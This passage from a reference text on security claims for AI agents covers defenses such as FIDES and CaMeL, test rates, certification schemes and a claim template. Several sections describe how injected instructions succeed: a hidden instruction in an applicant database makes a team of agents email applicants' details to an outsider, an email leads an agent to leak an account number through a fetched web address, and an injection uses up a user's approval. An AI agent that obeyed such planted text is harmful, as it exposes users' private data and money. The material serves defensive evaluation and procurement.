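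Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that handles such tasks better. It gives each piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether an outsider could have written it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter labels. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both. One untrusted sentence makes the whole summary untrusted. FIDES then enforces two basic rules. Untrusted data must not influence an action with consequences, and data may go only to people allowed to read it.

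Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted results from the planning model behind variable names, and if the model retrieves one, the rules restrict what it may do afterwards. The planning model can also send a yes-or-no question to a quarantined model, such as whether any email contains a meeting request. An attacker can influence the answer but cannot fit an instruction into it. The researchers left this feature out of their AgentDojo test, which used GPT-4o. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed.

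| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without rules, attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With rules, the researchers counted no successes against either, so the rules provide the security and FIDES mainly recovers some of the usefulness lost to them. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

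The result of zero successful attacks depends on what counts as a success. AgentDojo's own checks recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with rules, but the researchers inspected all three and discounted them. One reason they give for discounting such cases is that the rules allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, and an attacker may be satisfied with something the rules permit.

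### Attacks that the guarantees leave open

An injected instruction can still corrupt the content of an answer. For example, an attacker could use an email to make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, and the agent would deliver it without breaking a rule.

Users can also give a document control over what an agent does. If someone asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, an attacker who rewrites the file can change the payee. CaMeL's developers exclude this case from their threat model. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose plans can mark chosen untrusted data as trusted. Attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on a task that asked the agent to act on a file. When the researchers removed the ability to mark data as trusted, the attack failed, but so did honest requests of this kind. With one model, task completion fell from 75% to 62.5%.

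Errors in the tracking can also break a guarantee. Garby and colleagues describe a program that labels a customer "rich" and removes the label only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, nothing changes the label, so CaMeL treats the label as public and allows an email that reveals it. FIDES does not address this kind of leak, in which an observer learns a secret from an agent's choices, or leaks through timing.

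A guarantee for one agent may not hold for a team of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent treated the database's contents as data, but pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it obeyed the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers had switched policies off. A suitable policy might have blocked the email, but untrusted text had still added a step to an agent's plan.

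They then ran a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with a repaired version that sends untrusted values through a separate channel. A vendor using CaMeL in each agent could truthfully advertise the 0.2% rate, but could no longer say that untrusted text "cannot" change what the agents do.

Some products cannot use a fixed plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer, notes that in some tasks the planning model cannot choose the next step without processing untrusted content.

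The separation has worked well within its limits. *The Framing Gap* (2026) compared a simplified version of CaMeL with two other defenses: SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and a separate input channel for untrusted text. Reworded data-theft attacks succeeded against the other two but never against the CaMeL version, because the model that read the attacker's text had no access to the secret.

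### Removing one of three ingredients

A simpler way to get a guarantee is to leave something out of the product. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, though each can be harmless without the others. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an agent that knows a user's account number and summarises email. The agent leaks nothing if it has only the inbox tool or only a tool for fetching web pages, but if it has both, an email can make it leak the account number by fetching a web address that contains it.

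Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should do no more than two of the following without supervision: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. In Meta's example, an email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, working without access to any sensitive data, or sending email only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

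Buyers can easily use the rule to compare products, since they can ask each vendor which of the three its agent lacks. But the rule addresses only the worst outcomes. Meta says the rule does not cover spam, the agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers. It also says that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning.

Few products leave out any of the three. Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* scored 100 agents, and Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports that 98 of them combined all three. Adversa AI sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming results, but the finding is plausible because the combination makes agents useful.

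OpenAI offers the restriction as an option in ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, which removes one way of sending data out. Willison (2026) wrote that it "looks really good to me". However, the mode also switches off Agent Mode and Deep Research, which is a major drawback for anyone who wants an agent.

### Wording a guarantee so that someone can refute it

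A refutable guarantee has four parts. The example describes an invented email agent.

| Part | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protected action | What untrusted content cannot cause | The agent sends an email, attachment or invitation to an address outside the company |
| Trusted parts | The software, people and data that have to be sound | The user's request, the program that checks outgoing mail, the company's address list |
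| Assumptions | What has to be true where the customer uses the agent | All outgoing mail passes through the checking program; outsiders cannot edit the address list |
| Permitted exceptions | When the action may happen anyway | The user has seen and approved that exact message and recipient |

Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary version that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted content. He considers the agent secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary version. He proved or refuted this for 25 small model agents, using software that checks proofs.

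The results often depended on details that a vendor might leave out. A CaMeL-style agent was secure against every attack in the model, but it leaked if the attacker could see refused requests, such as in an error message. Another agent needed the user's approval before sending a reply, but the approval covered the sending tool rather than the message, so an injected instruction could use up the approval by sending private data before the real reply went out. Requiring approval of the exact message prevented this, although an attacker who could time the replies might still learn something.

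Vendors can also make a guarantee impossible to refute by assuming too much, as the profile behind the Windows 2000 certificate did. If a vendor listed the calendar as trusted, an attack like the meeting invitation sent to Google's assistant would expose customers without violating the guarantee. Dongol points out that a calendar is not a trusted source if outsiders can send invitations to it.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) contains both vague and refutable claims. It lists "sandboxing" among ChatGPT's protections and credits the business plans with "enterprise-grade data security", but neither phrase specifies an action that cannot happen. It also says that no live network requests leave OpenAI's network during browsing in Lockdown Mode, because the browsing uses stored pages. An outsider could refute the claim about live requests by recording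 one.

OpenAI lists the exceptions on another page, its *Lockdown Mode* help page. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Company administrators can leave connected apps on, and personal users can turn the mode off for a single chat. The page also says that OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak. Buyers need to see the exceptions beside the promise, because attackers will try to exploit them.

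A vendor that wants to call its agent "sandboxed" could write: "Code that the agent runs cannot send data to any computer outside our network by any route, including address lookups. We rely on our firewall and virtual machines to enforce this. We assume that the customer has left internet access off. There are no exceptions." A researcher could refute this claim by getting that code to send one byte to an outside computer, which the route that Check Point found would have allowed.

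A vendor could replace "enterprise-grade protection" with a specific claim: "In restricted mode, nothing in an email or document can make the agent delete a file or share it outside the company, unless the user has approved that file by name for that action and recipient. This relies on our permission server and assumes that every connected app goes through it." This claim promises far less than the slogan seems to, but a tester can try to break it in an afternoon.

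### Choosing between a guarantee and a tested rate

Design guarantees are easier to compare than rates measured in tests. If two vendors guarantee that no email can leave the company, the buyer can compare the assumptions and exceptions directly, without accounting for differences in the attackers, budgets or judges used in testing. A sound guarantee also holds against better-written attacks, because it does not depend on the model detecting them.

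A guarantee covers only the action it names, not false summaries or bad advice, whereas a tested rate can cover both. Like a tested rate, a guarantee should be reported with task-completion figures.

The two kinds of claim also fail differently. An agent with a tested rate of 1% will fail occasionally, and a careful customer can plan for that. A guarantee may hold for years and then fail every time once someone finds a flaw, and by then customers may have given the agent access they would otherwise have withheld. Vendors should therefore test their guaranteed products with attacks too, and report any successful attack as a broken guarantee, with the date of the fix, rather than average it into a rate.

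A guarantee is worth some loss of usefulness for actions that the buyer cannot undo, such as payments, deletions and sending out confidential files. For everything else the agent does, the buyer needs a tested rate, measured with the same restrictions in place. If the agent's job is to act on instructions in strangers' documents, a strict guarantee would block much of the work, so the buyer has to rely on the tested rate and on people checking the important actions.

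## Having the claim checked and keeping it current

A vendor can fill in every part of a security claim and still publish wrong figures, by mistake or on purpose, so buyers want someone else to check it. The value of that check depends on who pays for it, who picks the tests and who may publish the results.

### Six kinds of checker

| Checker | Who pays | Who picks the tests | Who may publish | How it goes wrong |
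|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller | Seller | Seller | Seller | Bad results disappear, or the test changes |
| Hired tester | Seller | Seller and tester agree the scope | Usually the seller | Narrow scope; buyers see only a flattering letter |
| Paid bounty | One or more sellers | Participants, within the rules | Depends on the rules | A quiet bounty may only mean a small prize |
| Shared competition | Sellers, sometimes governments | Organiser | Organiser | Sponsors get to see the attacks |
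| Accredited laboratory | Seller | A published scheme | The scheme publishes the certificate | Slow; laboratories compete for the seller's business |
| Government body | Taxpayers | The body | The body | Priorities change; developers may refuse access |

Sellers' own tests have advantages. A vendor can attack its product before release, switch off the safeguards, and repeat the test after every change. But when a vendor drops a test, outsiders can't tell whether it did so because the test was saturated or because the results had turned bad.

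A hired tester adds skill and a second opinion, but the client still controls the scope and often the report. Buyers can ask for a contract that lets the tester publish the scope, dates and number of findings whatever the outcome.

A bounty pays outsiders only for attacks that work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Reflection, describes a three-week bounty for indirect injections, run by Gray Swan, that Reflection is sponsoring with other developers. The bounty targets production agent harnesses, the software around the model in products already in use, so its results should be closer to a product claim than those of a model test. If nobody wins, the prize may have been too small to attract experts. An expert who charges $200 an hour and expects to need 40 hours gives up $8,000 of other work. With even odds of success, the prize has to exceed $16,000 to be worth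 the expert's time.

Gray Swan's shared competition on indirect injection had six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. No single seller controls it, although several of the companies it tests have sponsored it. The organisers have to choose one configuration for everybody. In the first competition, Dziemian and colleagues switched thinking off for ten of the 13 models so that models without the feature would not be at a disadvantage. This is fair to the models, but it makes the results less useful to customers who leave thinking on.

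Government bodies can test competing companies' models without being paid by any of the companies. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports CAISI's ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. ExploitBench measures how well a model writes attacks on software, so the scores don't indicate how well it resists injection. But they show that a public agency can run two companies' models through the same test and name them in the results. Whether the agency tests what buyers need is a political choice. According to MeriTalk, the White House's science adviser said in July 2025 that NIST should work on standards and measurement first and standardise evaluations later.

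A checker can test a claim by repeating only part of the vendor's test. Suppose a vendor reports that attackers broke 4 of 300 scenarios, and an outsider picks 30 of them at random and reruns the attacks. If the vendor's figure is accurate, the outsider has only a 6% chance of seeing at least two successes. That chance rises to 99% if attackers can really break 20% of the scenarios, but only to about 34% if they can break 4%. A small audit can therefore catch a gross misstatement but will probably miss a modest exaggeration.

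### Vendor-paid laboratories in Common Criteria

Accredited laboratories have the longest record of checking security claims. *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how the American Common Criteria scheme worked. The vendor chose any of ten accredited commercial laboratories and negotiated the price. A government body then reviewed the laboratory's results and issued the certificate. NIST checked the laboratories' competence every year.

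The arrangement gives laboratories a reason to please vendors. Ross Anderson pointed out in a 2001 paper on computer security that a vendor will shop around for the evaluator who asks the fewest questions or charges the least. Government review limits this, because a careless laboratory can lose its accreditation. Of 18 federal agencies, 15 told GAO that they had benefited from products evaluated under the scheme, and 11 had found them helpful in deciding what to buy.

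Cost and delay did more damage. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) cites studies in which a typical evaluation took two years and cost $250,000. American laboratories at the time reported $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months for EAL2, and $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years for EAL4. In FCW's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco manager said that 10 to 18 months was common and that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. A ten-month evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 that began in February 2026 would end in December, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.

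*Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013), by atsec, argues that cheaper evaluations involve less work and therefore less scrutiny. atsec sells evaluations, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it is right about work that people do by hand, such as reading design documents. The trade-off should be milder for agents, because programs can make thousands of attack attempts overnight.

GAO found that officials had never measured how effective the American scheme was, and recommended that they publish figures such as the number of flaws found and fixed. The Defense Department replied in 2007 that its limited staff were busy redesigning the review process and setting fees for vendors, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. A scheme for agents should collect these figures from the start, along with the number of products that failed and the number of certified products that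 attackers later broke.

Common Criteria's best idea for reducing cost is mutual recognition, under which member countries accept each other's certificates. A vendor can have a product evaluated once and sell it to governments in all the participating nations, which NSA (2023) counted at 31. But since 2014 the members have limited recognition mostly to EAL2 and below, unless the evaluation follows a Protection Profile that they developed together. Having the same grade was not enough to make them trust each other's deeper evaluations. Countries that want to share agent tests will also need to agree on the attacker, the budget and the counting rules, or vendors will go wherever the test is easiest.

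### A validated version or a patched one

FIPS 140 validation adds a queue for government review. OpenSSL released version 3.1.2 of its encryption library in August 2023 and announced the validation of that version's cryptographic module in March 2025, 19 months later. OpenSSL's support for the 3.1 series ended the same month. Customers could reduce the problem by combining the validated module with a newer version of the rest of the library. NIST has tried to shorten the queue with interim certificates, which require a lighter review and last two years instead of five.

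The delay can force customers to choose between a certified version and a patched one. In 2013 OpenSSL's developers learned that one of the random-number generators in their validated module did not work at all, even though the module had passed its laboratory tests. They did not fix it, because changing the code would have required revalidation and because cryptographers already suspected that generator of containing a back door. The fault was harmless, since evidently nobody used the generator, but the same rule would apply to a dangerous fault. In 2025 FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US agencies, responded to this problem with a policy that lets providers use patched versions of validated modules.

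A security claim about an agent should never give a vendor a reason to hold back a fix. The vendor could ship the fix at once and mark the claim "tested on the previous version; re-test due by 14 January". If that date passes without a result, the claim lapses.

### Lessons from antivirus testing

Antivirus products resemble AI agents more than encryption modules do, because their attackers change methods every day. Testing laboratories such as the German AV-TEST therefore repeat their tests every few months and date each result.

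Some vendors have submitted a product for testing that differed from the one their customers got. In 2015 AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and Virus Bulletin announced that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had submitted versions that used Bitdefender's detection engine. Qihoo had switched that engine off in the versions most of its customers used and relied on its own, which the laboratories said gave considerably less protection. They withdrew the product's awards for that year. A tester of agents should therefore buy the product through an ordinary account. The vendor of a hosted agent could also recognise a known tester's account and apply stronger safeguards to it, so the tester should spread the attacks over several accounts that don't carry its name.

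Testers can also get the configuration wrong. In February 2017 the security company CrowdStrike went to court to stop NSS Labs, a testing firm, from publishing a poor result for its Falcon product, arguing that NSS had obtained the software in breach of its licence terms. The judge refused to block publication. But when the companies settled in 2019, NSS withdrew the result and acknowledged that it had tested Falcon without properly enabling its prevention features. Vendors therefore need a right of reply when testers have a right to publish, so that they can point out such mistakes before buyers act on the figure.

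The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testers, adopted a standard for testing anti-malware products in 2018. Under the standard, a tester tells vendors about the test, publishes a plan for choosing samples and configuring products, and lets vendors comment on and dispute the results. AMTSO then states whether the tester followed the standard. The standard governs how testers behave and does not set a minimum detection rate for products.

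NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors that year, alleging that they had conspired to shut out testers who refused to follow the standard. NSS dropped the case in 2019 and closed in 2020, so no court decided whether it was right. Even so, if the largest AI agent developers control an organisation's test rules, the organisation could exclude a tester whose methods embarrass them. Independent testers and buyers should hold enough votes to prevent that.

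Licence terms can silence testers more directly. Since the 1980s, software companies have used "DeWitt clauses", which forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission. They are named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose measurements had made Oracle's database look slow. In 2003 a New York court barred Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from telling customers that they needed its consent to publish reviews or test results. A 2016 US law voids such restrictions in standard contracts with individuals, but a company that negotiates its own contract may still agree to one. Buyers of agents should have the clause removed. They should also get written permission to attack the product, because usage policies often forbid attempts to get around safeguards.

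### Keeping a claim valid

Anthropic released four versions of its Opus model between February and July 2026, about one every seven weeks. A vendor can't keep a claim current at that pace if each release needs a new laboratory certificate, but it can combine several cheaper measures.

The simplest way to keep a claim current is to give it an expiry date. The date matters even if the product never changes, because attackers improve, as they did in CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ninety days is a reasonable limit for a rate measured against an adaptive attacker. Most products will have changed by then, so the date mainly protects customers who stay on an old version.

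The claim should also list the changes that end it early. Common Criteria offers a model, in which a vendor with a new version can ask for a full re-evaluation or for a review of the changes alone. Reviewing the changes on paper works poorly for agents, because nobody can predict from new model weights which attacks will succeed. The agent should therefore be tested again after any change on the list.

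| Change | What the vendor does before reusing the old figure |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a second model that handles some requests | Full test on every surface |
| Safeguard removed, replaced or switched off by default | Full test on the surfaces it protects |
| New tool, connector or permission | Full test on the surfaces it affects |
| Edited system prompt, or new settings for reasoning, memory or confirmation | Short regression test |
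| An outsider publishes an attack that works | Test of that attack and variants of it within 14 days |
| New price, design or documentation | Nothing |

A regression test is a small, fixed check that a new release is no worse than the last. Suppose attackers broke 1.3% of scenarios in the full test. At each release, the vendor runs 60 new scenarios of the same kind and orders another full test if attackers break three or more. The table gives the chance that a release triggers another full test, assuming the scenarios are independent.

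| Share of scenarios attackers can now break | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1.3%, unchanged | 5% |
| 2.7% | 22% |
| 5% | 58% |
| 10% | 95% |

The short test will almost certainly catch a collapse, but it will miss a doubling of the rate nearly four times in five, so it can't replace the full test when the model changes. Over a dozen releases, a product that never got worse would also have a 43% chance of at least one false alarm, so an alarm should lead to a full test rather than a public announcement. The vendor should always compare results with the last full test, because comparing each release only with the one before could miss a series of small declines.

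When a full test confirms that results have worsened, the vendor should tell customers and publish the old and new figures on the page that carried the original claim. NIST publishes lists of historical and revoked FIPS certificates for the same purpose. A notice could help attackers find weaknesses, but the vendor can reduce that risk by naming the affected surface without describing the attack, and by making repairs before giving notice. The time allowed for repairs should be short and fixed in advance, because otherwise a vendor could keep delaying the notice by saying that repairs were still under way.

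### Standards, certificates and ratings in late 2026

The US government has asked the right questions but has not yet produced a test. In its January request for information, NIST asked how to assess a particular agent's security, how patching agents differs from patching other software, and what documentation users get. In February it launched a programme for agent standards, and its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines, work on protocols, and security evaluations to inform "consumer comparison".

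*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that existing security practices need adapting. Commenters wanted guidance, information-sharing and standards from the government. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the most common request was to extend NIST's existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. Cybersecurity Dive reports that industry groups also urged the government not to rush into regulation; NIST is not a regulator in any case.

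Readers searching for later documents will need new terms. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", and CAISI has become CAISSI. In *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST plans sets of security controls for single agents and for teams of agents, but by the October update it had offered only an outline for predictive systems. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. Shared terms would make threat models easier to compare, but a vendor could use them correctly without testing anything.

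NIST's work on measurement is closer to what buyers need. NIST has drafted practices for automated benchmarks of models and agents, for use by outside evaluators as well as developers. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), an August draft, is intended partly for procurement specialists. But it helps each organisation build an assessment for its own needs, so two organisations could follow it and get results that can't be compared. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July, instead runs volunteers' models on hidden data, and NIST (2026) says all participants face the same data and metrics. That is the right design for agent security too, but the first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

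Procurement law could turn voluntary standards into conditions of sale. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Mahmood (2026) notes that the 2026 US defence act orders the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI and impose requirements on contractors. The act sets no timetable for this work, and the requirements would not affect developers who don't sell to the Pentagon.

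The European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, around the start of 2026. It requires developers to test systems before release and to treat a major update as a new version that needs its own tests. It sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 offers more help in judging whether a defence is adequate, but it is still a draft.

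The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. They include assessing risks, testing regularly, fixing flaws and selling products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. That last duty is hard to apply to agents, because every vendor knows that some injections will work and the Act does not specify a tolerable success rate. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but browsers belong to a stricter class that allows self-assessment only if the manufacturer follows recognised standards. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, so the law already contains a trigger for re-testing.

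Private schemes move faster. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines an audit of the vendor's controls with technical tests, including attacks by outside testers. A certificate lasts a year, and the vendor has to repeat the tests every quarter. AIUC-1 comes closer than the public schemes to requiring a measured result, but its published requirements don't set a success rate that every agent must beat. The company also arranges insurance for agents, so it has a reason to care about real losses but also to certify many customers.

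Security companies publish ratings too. Adversa AI bases its scores on public evidence of how exposed agents are, how much damage a compromise could do and how good their defences are. It found no public evidence for 83% of the defences that vendors claimed. It advises buyers to score each agent both as shipped and as configured, and to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked hard for problems. That advice is sound, but it also points to a limit of the ratings, because a score based on public evidence depends on how much a vendor publishes as well as on how secure the product is.

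| Scheme | What the vendor must show | Measured result required? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent work | Nothing; it is voluntary | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A secure process that includes testing | Tests, but no set rate |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Risk assessment, testing, repairs and reports | Tests, but no set rate |
| AIUC-1 | Controls, plus tests every quarter | Yes, but no common pass mark |
| Adversa AI's rating | Nothing; the company uses public evidence | No |

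None of these schemes would let a buyer compare two vendors' attack success rates. A buyer can still use them to find out whether a vendor tests at all, which is worth knowing about a small company with no system card.

### When a false claim is unlawful

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision, even if the vendor did not intend to deceive anyone. Vendors must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it, and a vendor that advertises a test result needs a test that supports it.

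Several cases have involved claims like those that agent vendors make. The FTC alleged in 2020 that Zoom had made a false design guarantee by promising end-to-end encryption for meetings while keeping keys that could unlock them. In 2016 Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sells software to dentists, paid $250,000 to settle charges that it had advertised industry-standard encryption but used a weaker method.

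In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent tests on general text had found 53% accuracy. The detector's model had been trained mainly on academic writing. An agent vendor would take a similar risk if it measured a 1% attack success rate on coding tasks and advertised that rate for a browser agent. The FTC also acted in 2024 against Evolv, whose AI-based scanners had failed to catch some weapons in schools. The settlement let certain schools cancel their contracts, so the FTC's protection extends beyond individual consumers.

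A court may treat "enterprise-grade" as a boast that no reasonable buyer would take literally, but "blocks 99% of prompt injections" is a statement of fact that the vendor has to support. A vendor who publishes exact figures therefore takes on more legal risk than one who publishes slogans, although accurate figures published with their test conditions are a good defence.

Enforcement is also slow and selective. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and most cases settle without a ruling. The False Claims Act is a stronger deterrent for vendors who sell to the US government. In 2025 Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold agencies systems with security weaknesses and misrepresented their compliance with security standards. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone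 had broken into the systems.

A private buyer can get similar protection by writing the security claim into the contract as a warranty, along with the tested configuration, the expiry date and a duty to report worse results. If the claim is false, the buyer can seek a refund or damages without waiting for a regulator.

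## A claim template, filled in and tested by a buyer

A vendor can fit a complete security claim on one page. The template below follows the steps for making a claim, from naming the configuration to setting an expiry date and a result that would prove the claim false. It is this reference's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted it. The last column shows example entries for Teasel, an invented browser agent that compares prices and shops for its user. An asterisk marks the fields that are essential to a buyer.

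| Field | What the vendor states | Example: Teasel 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim* | The rate, its unit, the number of attempts and the confidence level | When an attacker gets one attempt at each scenario, at most 1% of attempts succeed, at 95% confidence |
| Tested configuration* | Exact versions and settings, and any other model that may take over | Default installation of 2.1.4; no second model; page filter 1.7 on; thinking on; hash of the system prompt attached; tools for browsing, reading email and paying; empty memory at the start of each attempt |
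| Threat model* | What the attacker controls, knows, sees and wants, and which attackers the test leaves out | A stranger who writes reviews and listings, has read the public documentation and cannot see the user's screen; six goals, listed in an annex; leaves out malicious users, poisoned tools and compromised suppliers |
| Attacker's effort* | People, hours, programs, computing, practice runs and live attempts | One expert for 40 hours; one attack program, with version and date; $2,000 of computing; 5,000 practice runs; up to 100 live attempts per scenario |
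| Tests* | Fixed and adaptive tests, how to draw new scenarios, and what the vendor trained on | 600 scenarios drawn at random from 6,000 (40 user tasks × 25 page layouts × 6 goals), none used in training; also 500 old public attacks, all of which failed |
| Results* | Counts, upper bounds and the judge's errors | Attackers broke 1 of 600 scenarios within 1 attempt (bound 0.8%), 5 within 10 (1.7%) and 14 within 100 (3.6%); the judge caught 57 of 60 known successes, and people checked every success it flagged |
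| Severity | The successes and losses for each goal | Within 100 attempts: 9 spam reviews, 4 disclosed addresses, 1 email copied into a web form; no money lost |
| Usefulness* | Tasks completed with and without safeguards, false alarms, delay | 84% of ordinary tasks with safeguards, 88% without; false alarms in 3% of tasks; 2 seconds' delay per page |
| Design guarantees | Protected action, trusted parts, assumptions and exceptions, or "none" | No web page or email can make Teasel pay anyone unless the user has approved that payee and amount; relies on the payment server; assumes that all payments go through it; no exceptions |
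| Tester and funding | Who tested, who paid and who may publish | An outside firm; the vendor paid; the firm may publish the counts whatever they are |
| Dates | When the tests ran and when the claim expires | 2–13 November 2026; expires 11 February 2027, or earlier if the configuration changes |
| Refuting result* | An outcome that would show the claim to be false | Ten or more successes in 500 new scenarios with one attempt at each; for the guarantee, one unapproved payment |

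The severity row lists money lost separately from information leaked. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish a loss of ¥50 from one of ¥40,000. The paper reports the money lost as one figure and the leaked information as another, giving login credentials more weight than personal details. The template uses only counts, to which buyers can apply their own weights.

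Small vendors may not be able to afford such a test, but they can reduce its cost by making fewer attempts. Teasel's expert costs $8,000 at $200 an hour, and the attack program adds $2,000. If each run of the agent costs 20 cents, 60,000 runs (600 scenarios with 100 attempts each) cost another $12,000, mostly for repeated attempts. A vendor that made one attempt at each of 300 scenarios would spend $60 on runs and could still claim "at most 1%" for single attempts if none succeeded. With 59 scenarios and no successes, it could claim "at most 5%".

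The objection still has some force, because a buyer may mistake a wide bound from a small test for a sign of a weak product, and writing the scenarios costs money. Large developers already share some of that work. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues on Gray Swan's competition has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes. Small vendors could write a shared set of scenarios in the same way, or a large customer could pay for the test as part of a purchase.

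### The fields a buyer can't do without

A field is essential if a vendor could make a weak product look strong by leaving it blank. A vendor that doesn't have to describe the configuration or the attacker can test a locked-down version or hire an unskilled attacker. An agent that refuses every task would get a perfect score if the vendor didn't also have to report its usefulness. And a vendor that hasn't said in advance what result would refute its claim can dismiss any bad test as unfair.

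Anthropic's July and September 2026 cards show how much these fields matter. Each row below gives two attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: Opus 4.8 could take over some requests | 0.56% of attempts | 2.68% of attempts |
| Coding: Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its attacker, Shade | 2.68% of attempts | 90.93% of attempts |
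| Computer use: Gray Swan corrected the thinking setting | 0.39% of attempts | 3.57% of attempts |
| Gray Swan's benchmark grew from 1,130 attacks to 1,804 | 2.0% within 15 attempts | 4.8% within 15 attempts |

In the first row, classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests could pass those requests to an older model. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5, which probably explains most of the increase. The third row corrects a mistake by Gray Swan, which had labelled some runs "without thinking" when a changed default setting meant that thinking was on. Older models answering requests may also have contributed to the last two increases. A buyer who knew only the name "Opus 5" could have come across any of these figures.

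The results field needs a definition of success as well as a count. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 66 of 86 papers on threats to agents used an attack success rate or something similar as their headline result, but that these rates measured different things. The injection success rate, for example, counts an attack as successful once a malicious record enters the agent's memory, even if the agent never acts on it. The survey recommends stating the denominator and success condition, and always reporting how often the whole attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues add that testers should specify how they combine the results of single attempts into one rate.

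The other four fields help a buyer decide what to buy and whom to trust, but two rates can be comparable without them. If a claim has no expiry date, for example, the buyer can set one.

### Existing forms and questionnaires

Several existing forms include parts of the template. VentureBeat's grid is the quickest to complete, and it covers surfaces, repeated attempts and outside attackers. It has no rows for confidence bounds, usefulness, expiry or the attacker's budget, so two vendors could fill in every cell after testing against very different attackers.

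The report format in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) is closer. It includes the agent's configuration, a threat model, the scenarios, pass thresholds, test results and the conditions for withdrawing a release. It also includes 95% confidence intervals and plots of how often the judge agrees with people. It doesn't list who paid for the tests or what result would refute the claims. The format suits a developer deciding whether to release an agent, who can look at the raw data and doesn't need to refute anyone's claims.

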